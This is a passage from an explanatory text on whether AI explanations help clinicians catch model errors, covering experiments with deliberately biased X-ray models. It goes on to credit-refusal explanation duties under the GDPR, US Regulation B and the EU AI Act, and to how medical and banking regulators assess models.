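Many clinicians want a model to explain its warnings so that they can tell good ones from bad ones. Interviews can't show whether explanations help with this, because clinicians often don't know which predictions were wrong. In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan deliberately introduced mistakes into a model's predictions and found that explanations did almost nothing to help clinicians notice them.

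### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

The experiment was about acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some patients have two or all three at once, and each condition needs a different treatment.

Online, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely each of the three diagnoses was. The magazine The Hospitalist reports that the first two descriptions came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The study randomly assigned 226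 clinicians to see heat maps beside the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

For three of the six patients with AI, the model was reasonably accurate. For the other three it had a planted bias. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three versions, of which each clinician met one:

- pneumonia was always highly likely if the patient was 80 or older
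- heart failure was always highly likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more
- COPD was always highly likely if the researchers had put the X-ray through a certain image filter

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the two models' heat maps for a patient with pneumonia. The sound model's map coloured relevant parts of the lung. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its map coloured the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because low bone density indicates a patient's age.

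| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | (baseline) | 73% |
| Sound model, prediction alone | +2.9 | 76% |
| Sound model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 | 64% |

A clinician who ignored the biased model would have stayed at about 73% accuracy. Clinicians shown the heat maps regained roughly a fifth of the lost accuracy, but Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that the difference was not significant, so it could be due to chance.

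The same caution applies to the heat maps' extra 1.5 points with the sound model. Each group made about 2,000 judgements with that model, so the margin of error is at least 2.6 points either way. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that wrong predictions do harm than that heat maps have any effect.

### Why the heat maps did not rescue anyone

Jabbour's team had expected the opposite result. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations were meant to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Faults in real models are usually harder to see.

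One reason may be that most of the clinicians weren't looking for a fault. Nearly 67% did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. A clinician who doesn't know this has little reason to treat a coloured collarbone as a warning, and may think that the map is slightly imprecise or that the model has detected something in the bone that she can't see.

Even a suspicious clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the model, not disease. Then she has to notice that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that this prediction is worthless, and make the diagnosis without it. The last step is hard too, since unaided clinicians were wrong about a quarter of the time.

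The heat map also gave her no evidence against the diagnosis. The biased model mostly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed illnesses the patients didn't have. Colouring the spine doesn't show that the lungs are clear. At the Siemens factory, inspectors could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing. Here, examining the marked spot didn't help her check the diagnosis, although it was useful to know that the model had marked it.

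The biased model gave every patient over 80 the same answer. This pattern would have been easier to spot over more cases, but each clinician saw only three patients with that model, and its predictions for the other two diagnoses were sound.

The researchers suggest that more training or explanations in words might help. "The model is predicting pneumonia because this patient is old" would be much harder to misread than a collarbone highlighted in yellow. The study has the usual limits of an online exercise, and its participants were younger than average. Radiologists, who study X-rays all day, might have done better with the heat maps. But the participants were the clinicians who decide on treatment, and a hospital would expect them to catch such an error.

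### Hiding the predictions that are wrong

If clinicians can't recognise a wrong prediction, the software could hide it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same illness in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the model was wrong about at least one diagnosis. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The message also replaced a few correct predictions, because no real filter would be perfect.

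The results below cover only the diagnoses that the filter picked out, nearly all of which the model had wrong.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but did not restore needed treatment that patients weren't getting. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but many still seem to have taken it to mean that the patient didn't. Jabbour and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily than the hidden one. For these patients, missing a needed treatment may be worse than giving an unnecessary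 one.

The comparison favours the method more than use in a hospital would, because the researchers used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to decide what to hide. They also tested each AI group only against the clinicians' unaided decisions, so they did not test whether the improvement from 50% to 55% was statistically significant.

Less training seems to have made clinicians more vulnerable to wrong predictions, which lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. Experience with similar software may protect against misreading a deferral. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 among those who had. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

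### Estimating the age of a pregnancy

The Michigan experiments used deliberately bad predictions. In an Oxford study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) examined what explanations add when the model is much better than the people using it. They asked nine sonographers (specialists who carry out ultrasound scans) and one trainee obstetric doctor to estimate how far along a pregnancy was from an ultrasound image of the foetus's head.

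Each of them judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart:

1. They saw the image alone, and were wrong by 23.5 days on average.
2. They also saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks. The average error fell to 15.7 days.
3. They also saw an explanation, and the error fell to 14.3 days.

The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model had matched to similar parts of the new one, with heat maps marking the regions. The researchers chose this approach because it resembles how a person might judge a scan by eye.

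The drop from 15.7 to 14.3 days was not significant. Nicolson and colleagues tested it as if different people had taken part in each stage, which wastes information. Using the individual figures in the paper to compare each person with their own earlier result gives an average drop of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 4.5 days to a rise of 1.7. The change is still not significant, but a useful benefit remains possible.

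Individual results also varied widely around the average. Six people became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Neither experience nor age predicted who would benefit. One participant, whose error rose by 4.4 days, said the explanations had made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another, whose error barely changed, said they needed no explanation of an algorithm that had been proved accurate.

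Some of this spread may be ordinary variation between sessions. Nobody repeated the task with the predictions alone, so it's hard to say how much. It probably isn't all noise, because the people who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved.

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the surest way to improve was to copy it. One participant's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% after, and their error dropped by 7.1 days. For the person who lost interest, the share within the range fell from 97% to 69%. In this study, explanations helped largely by persuading people to agree with a good model. Helping people catch a bad model is a different task, and the same persuasion would have been harmful with the biased model in Michigan.

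The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally measure the head and look the result up on a growth chart, and are not trained to judge age by eye. In work they know well, they might need the model less and be better able to assess its reasons.

### When clinicians accept more of the advice

In the study of blood ordered before surgery, the clinicians who preferred clinical wording to raw SHAP charts also followed the advice more closely when they had that wording. In the original paper, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), the 63 surgeons and physicians made each decision once on their own and again after seeing the system's advice. The advice came in three forms, with six cases for each: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with the chart and an interpretation in clinical terms.

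The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the system's answer:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first answer}-\text{final answer}}{\text{first answer}-\text{system's answer}}$$

If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends six, and she settles on four, the weight is (2 − 4) / (2 − 6) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

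Among senior doctors, the average weight was 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP added, and 0.73 with both SHAP and the clinical interpretation. Among trainees, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59 to 0.73. In surgical departments, the rise was much smaller, from 0.48 to 0.58, and could be due to chance.

The weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. Suppose the system recommends six units to the doctor who planned two, but the patient needs three. With a weight of 0.34 she orders about 3.4 units, which is nearly correct. With a weight of 0.73 she orders about 4.9, so the more convincing explanation made her decision worse. If the patient had needed six units, the same explanation would have improved her decision. Acceptance is a reasonable target only for advice that someone has already shown to be good.

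It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the content of the clinical text. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public compared explanations presented as text and as charts. The format often made the difference, and people tended to prefer text. A comparison with a fluent but uninformative placebo text would have shown whether the doctors were responding to the medical content.

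Clinicians' trust in an AI can also be a poor guide to whether its explanations help them catch its mistakes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in an AI's diagnoses by 17.5%. The AI also displayed its confidence in each diagnosis, but average trust was almost the same when that confidence was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96). Trust varied much more with whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't. They seem to have judged the AI by their own opinion of the case and paid little attention to the confidence it displayed.

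Clinicians' stated trust can even contradict their behaviour. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some of the AI's advice than in a familiar checklist, yet were more likely to agree with the AI. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, health professionals reported no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding when they got an explanation.

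Nicolson and colleagues cite a more worrying case, in which adding an explanation to a model's wrong recommendation made doctors' choices of antidepressants worse. An explanation gives reasons for whatever the model predicted, and those reasons may sound just as good when the prediction is wrong.

### Explanations a specialist can check

Whether an explanation exposes an error seems to depend partly on what a clinician can use it to check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared several types of explanation for software that judges how far a cancer has spread. It reports from interviews that marks on the image helped users catch local mistakes, because they could look at each supposed tumour and verify it, but didn't help them judge how the model had got from the tumours to the cancer's stage. An explanation closer to clinical reasoning won the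 most trust but took more effort to read.

This fits the Michigan result fairly well. A radiologist can check a mark on a suspected tumour by looking, but a ward doctor who sees the spine coloured in has to work out what that means about the model.

How much clinicians benefit from explanations depends partly on their expertise. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved diagnosis by emergency and internal medicine doctors. Radiologists improved only slightly, probably because they already knew where to look. Although non-specialists have more to gain from correct annotations, they are also less able to recognise wrong ones. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that an MIT study of skin disease also found that both benefits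 and risks varied with expertise.

### Explain the case or test the model

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that explanations of individual cases falsely reassure clinicians, and that hospitals should rely on validation. They call for "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues), which means testing a model on patients like those in its training data and on patients from elsewhere.

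There are good grounds for the first half of the argument. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there. A coloured patch on the lung could mean that the model recognised pneumonia or that it misread a harmless shadow. The doctor has to work out the reason herself, and if she already suspects pneumonia, she will probably assume that the model recognised it. Nicolson and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations have been ineffective at revealing when a model relies on a misleading pattern. Explanations also take effort to read, which Ghassemi and colleagues think can cancel out the benefit.

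Validation, by contrast, can expose a model's fault without relying on a tired doctor to notice it. Suppose a hospital tests the biased pneumonia model on 1,000 past patients, 100 of whom are 80 or older, and 30% of each age group have pneumonia. The model is right about 80% of the younger patients, or 720 people. It diagnoses pneumonia in every older patient, so it is right about only 30 of them. Its overall accuracy is 75%, which the hospital might accept. Calculating accuracy separately for each age group gives 80% and 30%, which makes the fault obvious before the model is used on a ward.

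But the hospital has to split the results by age to see this, and it has to measure more than how many pneumonia cases the model catches, because the model catches every case in the older group. The bias towards heart failure would show up in a breakdown by weight. The COPD bias depended on an image filter, and few hospitals would think to group their X-rays by filter. If the affected group is too small to change the average much, validation finds only the failures that somebody has thought to look for.

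This is a reason to keep explanations, though perhaps to give them to different people. An engineer who looked through heat maps for a few hundred patients might well ask why the model kept marking the spine. Unlike a ward doctor looking at one patient's heat map, she would have time, would expect faults, and could run a further test to confirm her suspicion.

Nicolson and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than Ghassemi does. They think the problem may be that explanations don't match how clinicians reason, and suggest links to diagnostic guidelines, clearer screens and training. The failure of unfamiliar heat maps is not reason enough to give up on explanations, and the heat maps at Siemens show that some formats do work. Still, no one should assume that an explanation works without evidence. Jabbour, whose experiment tested heat maps on a fault that should have been unusually easy to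 reveal, told The Hospitalist that researchers should focus on careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them.

A doctor who knows that the model is right about 75% of patients still has to decide whether to trust its prediction for a particular patient.

### The model's record on similar cases

One possible answer is to show a clinician how often the model has been right about patients like the one she is treating. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 American adults recruited online. The participants weren't clinicians, and their task was to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and working hours.

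The researchers found similar cases by training a decision tree to predict when the original model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into small groups based on where the model tended to make mistakes, and the screen showed the model's accuracy for the relevant group. For example, it might show that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for similar individuals. These figures don't explain the prediction, because they don't show how the model reached it.

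After ten practice rounds, everyone judged 40 people and learned after each judgement whether it was right. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40.

| What the participants saw | Correct answers | Out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | 31.2 |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 31.6 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 31.8 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and record on similar people | 81.5% | 32.6 |
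| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | 33.0 |

The overall accuracy figure made no significant difference. People who saw the record on similar cases did significantly better than people without AI, but so did people who saw an ordinary confidence score, who had the highest average. Copying the AI every time would have scored 32 out of 40, only one fewer than the best group's average.

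The evidence that the record improves on the prediction alone is weaker still. The gain was 2.5 points, and the paper's standard errors imply a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. The comparison with no AI wasn't properly randomised, because the researchers recruited the no-AI group separately.

Behzad and colleagues also deliberately included misleading figures. For four of the AI's eight mistakes, the record and the confidence score were appropriately low, but for the other four they were misleadingly high. Both groups believed the figures, which therefore helped only when they were accurate. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, both groups were less likely to follow the AI into mistakes with a low figure and more likely to follow it into mistakes with a high one.

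*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by members of the same team, later applied these results to doctors. It says that the record on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original experiment doesn't support this. In those cases, the record made people more likely to accept the wrong answer than seeing the prediction alone did. They accepted it slightly less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant.

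The idea is still attractive for hospitals because it lets doctors use validation results at the bedside. In the pneumonia example, a doctor with an 85-year-old patient would read that the model had been right about only 30% of similar patients. She wouldn't have to interpret a coloured spine or know that models can be biased. But the figure depends on who counts as similar. If the software grouped patients by symptoms and ignored age, it could show her a figure close to the reassuring 75%. It also couldn't warn her about the image filter unless someone had recorded which X-rays had gone through it.

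## People refused credit, and the regulators

Unlike a doctor or a fraud analyst who disagrees with a model, a person refused credit by one can't act on her own view instead. She didn't choose the software, may not know it exists, and depends on the company that refused her to explain the decision. None of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues listed in 2020 gave explanations to people in her position. EU and US law both entitle her to some account of the refusal, but their requirements differ.

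### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the highest court on EU law, which ruled in February 2025 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

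CK wanted to know how D&B had reached its assessment. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. D&B sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She learned very little from this, and the information also seems to have been wrong, because the score showed very good credit standing and so could not account for a refusal.

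The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to disclose more. D&B challenged the order, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city declined because it thought D&B had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the judgment.

CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert's list was long:

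- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value
- scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Vienna court asked the CJEU in 2022 whether the GDPR went that far. The answer came more than five years after CK won her first judgment.

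### What the Court required

The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. D&B had to provide it in a concise form that she could easily understand. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand the decision and challenge it. The GDPR gives people the right to have a human look at an automated decision, to give their side and to contest it, but they can't make much use of these rights without knowing the reasons for the decision.

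The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. Someone who received a formula with 40 weights would have to find her own value for each input, work out the units and do the sum, and she might still not see which inputs had led the company to refuse her the contract. However, a company still has this duty when its model is complicated. At the least, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used.

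The word "actually" also matters, because the law requires an account of what happened. The Court held that CK could demand the credit profile that D&B had actually supplied to the phone operator, and that D&B had to explain how it reached that profile if it differed from the result she had received. "Equal weighting" only sounds like a reason, much like the placebo explanations in the fraud experiment.

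The Court suggested to the Vienna judges that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, meaning a statement of how far changes in CK's data would have led to a different result. It left the decision to them and did not promise companies that one counterfactual would always be enough. A single counterfactual may mention only one input, and it is doubtful whether the person would learn from it which data the company had used.

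A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much she may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU ruled that this conflicted with the GDPR because it decided the outcome in advance instead of case by case.

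So although CK could do little with the formula, a technically competent authority could still use it to check whether the short explanation she received was true.

The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. A credit agency could argue that it only supplies a score and that somebody else decides. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, an earlier case from Germany, the agency SCHUFA calculated scores but did not itself grant or refuse loans. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But if a bank employee seriously weighs the score against other evidence, this part of the GDPR may not cover the applicant.

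### Specific reasons in the United States

American law focuses on the reasons for a refusal rather than the procedure. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

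The reasons a lender gives must be the ones that counted in the decision, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of employment" in the notice without saying how long would have been enough.

If a report from a credit reporting company contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name that company, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report, which she can check for mistakes, according to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice*. PYMNTS notes that her rights depend on how the lender obtained a record. A history of rent payments may bring different rights if it came from a reporting company than if the lender got it another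 way, and the applicant may not know which.

The federal consumer bureau, the CFPB, published two pieces of guidance on how these rules apply to complex models. The first, in 2022, confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. The second, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it did not accurately describe what had happened. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

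The legal duty survives, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), notes that the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once and did not dispute the content of any of them. Its new policy was to avoid issuing guidance. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents*, the bureau will reissue a document only if the guidance is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. Under the 2022 guidance, as the law firm Krieg DeVault describes it, a lender couldn't excuse itself by claiming that its technology was too opaque to understand. That still seems the natural reading of the law, which requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complex models, but the bureau has withdrawn the guidance that said so.

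The bureau also changed Regulation B itself, effective July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes three major changes, none of them to refusal notices. One could still affect people who receive notices, because the bureau now holds that the Act does not cover lending practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A notice covers one person, so it can't reveal this kind of disadvantage, which appears only when someone compares many applicants.

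Some states are going further. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that Colorado will require banks from January 2027 to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. State rules adopted since then also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing all the data makes errors easier to find but doesn't show which items mattered, so a customer with 200 entries on file would also need the list of main reasons.

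### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It puts most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

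| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What it means for a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | The software company must make the system clear enough for the bank to interpret its scores and use them properly |
| 14 | Provider | Staff who oversee the system | Bank staff must be able to understand the scores, override them and stop the system |
| 26 | Deployer | Staff and affected people | The bank must appoint trained staff to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it uses one |
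| 86 | Deployer | Affected people | An applicant can ask the bank what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, point out that little of this directly concerns the person using the software. They studied a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, meant to help staff decide whom to move when beds run out. The clinician has to make that decision, but the Act mostly regulates the companies and institutions around her. It requires effective human oversight without specifying what she should see. European standards bodies are writing more detailed requirements, and Hummel and colleagues want researchers who study users to help shape how companies meet them. They also warn that explanation methods alone can't satisfy the Act, because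 it also requires risk management, good data, record-keeping and security.

Article 86 is the part that most resembles CK's right. It could help someone the GDPR leaves out, because it covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output, as well as fully automated ones. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

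The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. The European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest start for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### One refusal explained three ways

A hypothetical case makes the practical differences between these laws easier to see. A lender automatically refuses anyone who scores below 600. Its model starts everyone at 700 points, then deducts 40 for each missed payment in the past two years and one for each per cent of the applicant's credit card limit in use. It adds two points for each month in her current job, up to 24 months.

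The applicant has two missed payments on record, owes €1,800 on a card with a €2,000 limit, and started her job five months ago. Her score is 700 − 80 − 90 + 10 = 540.

To rank the reasons for refusing an applicant, a lender needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. The commentary on Regulation B allows several methods, including comparing the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants. The choice of method can change the order of the reasons.

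| Input | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average for all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −80 | −40 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
| Card balance | −90 | −80 | 10 | −40 | 50 |
| Time in job | +10 | +24 | 14 | +40 | 30 |

Missed payments come first in both rankings. The card balance comes last in one and second in the other, so a lender that listed only two reasons might leave it out. Both lists would be accurate, because the rankings are based on different questions.

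Leaving out the card balance would be unfortunate, because it is the only thing she can change quickly. If she had owed €600 instead of €1,800, she would have been using 30% of her limit and scored exactly 600. She can't undo a missed payment, and even the full 24 months in her job would have brought her only to 578.

| Explanation | What the lender could write | Legal demand it fits best | What she can do with it |
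|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked reasons | "Main reasons: missed payments; short time in current job" | The US duty to give specific main reasons | Check the entries that counted most against her |
| Counterfactual | "We would have accepted you if you had owed €600 or less on your card" | The GDPR, if the court finds it sufficient | Pay off €1,200 and apply again |
| Procedure | "We scored your missed payments, card balance and time in your job. Missed payments and a high balance lower the score. We refuse anyone below 600, and you scored 540" | The GDPR's "procedure and principles", and part of Article 86 | Check all three inputs, and object to how the lender used them |

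None of the three explanations would necessarily satisfy every law. The description of the procedure lists every input but does not identify the main reasons for this refusal, so it would probably fail in the United States. The ranked list leaves out the card balance, so a European applicant would not learn that the lender had used it. The counterfactual is the most helpful for a new application, but it gives her no reason to check her payment record.

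Suppose one of the missed payments is a mistake. With the counterfactual alone, she would save up €1,200 to reach the threshold. With the ranked list, she would see "missed payments", ask for her report and find the error. Correcting it would raise her score to 580, still 20 points short of approval. With both explanations, she could correct the error and then close the gap by paying off €400, saving €800.

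The error would also give her stronger grounds to contest the decision, though she couldn't honestly claim the error had caused the refusal. A company that wanted to discourage complaints could emphasise this by choosing a counterfactual about her card balance. Regulators might reasonably ask companies to explain how they choose which counterfactual to send.

A counterfactual can also go out of date. By the time she has saved the money, the lender may have retrained its model or raised the threshold. Unless the lender agrees to honour the figure for a fixed period, she could mistake a statement about a past decision for a promise, and pay off debt to get a loan she still won't get. Paying it off may be sensible anyway, but not if she needs that money for rent.

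Real applicants may not work all this out. Most people refused credit are not used to reading scores, and even professional data scientists misread SHAP plots. The CJEU requires an explanation that the person can understand, but it doesn't specify how companies can check whether the person has understood it.

A lender could test this at modest cost by sending refused applicants different versions of the notice at random. It could then count how many found a genuine error in their records, how many could name a change that would help, and how many were approved when they reapplied. The last count may miss applicants who follow the advice and then get credit from a different lender.

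### What medical device regulators wanted

A regulator is responsible for a system's effect on thousands of people, so its main concern is seldom why one person was refused credit or given a particular diagnosis. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops at which the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, brought together regulators, clinicians and data scientists.

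The group examined three models that predict heart attack risk. The data scientists had built them from the records of 10,000 synthetic patients who resembled real ones.

| Model | High-risk patients caught | High-risk warnings that were right | Most important inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78% | 46% | History of angina, irregular heartbeat, rheumatoid arthritis |
| Random forest | 83% | 83% | Age, history of angina, weight |
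| Neural network | 75% | 43% | History of angina, age, irregular heartbeat |

The regulators valued the global explanations in the last column. The models used different inputs, so the regulators concluded that a developer should compare several models before choosing one and ask clinicians whether the top inputs made medical sense. They preferred a simple model if it performed about as well as a complex one. Here, the neural network was both the least transparent model and the least accurate.

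A global ranking can also prompt useful questions. In the logistic regression, a history of angina multiplied the odds of a heart attack by about 53. A figure that large might lead a reviewer to ask how doctors recorded angina, and whether some recorded it only after the heart attack. Living in the North East ranked fifth in the same model, which might reflect real differences in health or only how the data were assembled.

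By contrast, the regulators showed little interest in why a model had reached a particular decision. They mainly wanted to know whether clinicians could use local explanations safely. A sensible explanation didn't reassure them, because a wrong prediction could have one too. In one example, the neural network was 97% confident that a low-risk patient was at high risk. LIME attributed this to the patient being over 75 and heavy, with a history of stroke, kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, which are all good medical reasons. The regulators worried more about the opposite mistake, in which the model confidently classifies a high-risk patient as low-risk.

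That mistake came up in a pilot with eight other clinicians, who judged ten synthetic patients. For each patient, they first made their own diagnosis, then saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. The majority view differed from the model's for six patients, and in five of these cases clinicians switched to the model's answer.

Alattal and colleagues report that accuracy improved overall, mostly because clinicians had overestimated the risk to healthy patients. From their description, the majority seems to have gone from six correct diagnoses to nine. But in one of the five switches, clinicians had correctly identified a high-risk patient and then accepted the model's incorrect low-risk prediction. The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk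 system can stay aware of this tendency.

The pilot had no prediction-only condition, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the switches. Ten patients and eight clinicians are also too few to estimate how often such a mistake would happen.

The regulators were less rigorous when they compared the model's reasons with the clinicians'. They took agreement as a sign that the model had found the right risk factors, and suggested that where the reasons differed, the model might offer clinicians a new perspective. Either could be true, but the comparison can't be used to identify a bad model if both results count in the model's favour. That requires data on patients' outcomes, so the regulators also wanted thorough validation and separate results for different groups of patients.

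The workshops captured only a few regulators' opinions. Five of the 18 named members of the expert group worked for the MHRA, and two of those five helped write the paper. Still, their priorities are consistent with the evidence from hospitals, where local explanations did little to expose a model's mistakes but splitting the results by patient group could reveal them.

### What bank examiners look at

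Bank supervisors have long known about AI in lending. In a speech in Singapore, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) recalled that a colleague had mentioned its use in consumer loan decisions in 1997. FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Says Central Banks Must Keep Pace with Financial Market AI* lists bias, weak governance and models that are hard to explain among his concerns about using AI in credit decisions and trading.

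In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to ordinary AI, which the US government has called "super intelligence" since an executive order in September. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection, among other uses. The framework creates no new requirements for banks but shows what examiners may ask about.

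The framework lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when deciding how risky a use of AI is. Other factors include how serious a decision is, whether the bank can reverse it, how sensitive the data are, and how far the system acts on its own. A bank could therefore use a fairly opaque model to sort internal emails without much concern, but a model that refuses loans would deserve closer attention. Most of the framework covers other matters, such as what the bank allows the system to do, who is accountable for it, how the bank tests and monitors it, and what happens if it fails.

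The framework also states that using AI does not change a bank's existing legal obligations, but that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect that the bank has broken a rule. A bank that can't work out why its model refused an applicant will struggle to write that person an honest notice.

Examiners need more than the notices to find unfair lending. In November 2026, PYMNTS reports, the Federal Reserve warned that records of rent and employment can act as proxies for it. If discrimination by employers makes people from one ethnic group change jobs more often, a model that penalises short employment will refuse more of them. Each person's notice could correctly list "length of employment", but nobody could see the pattern from a single notice. An examiner would have to compare refusal rates between groups, then check whether length of employment predicts repayment well enough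 to justify its effect.

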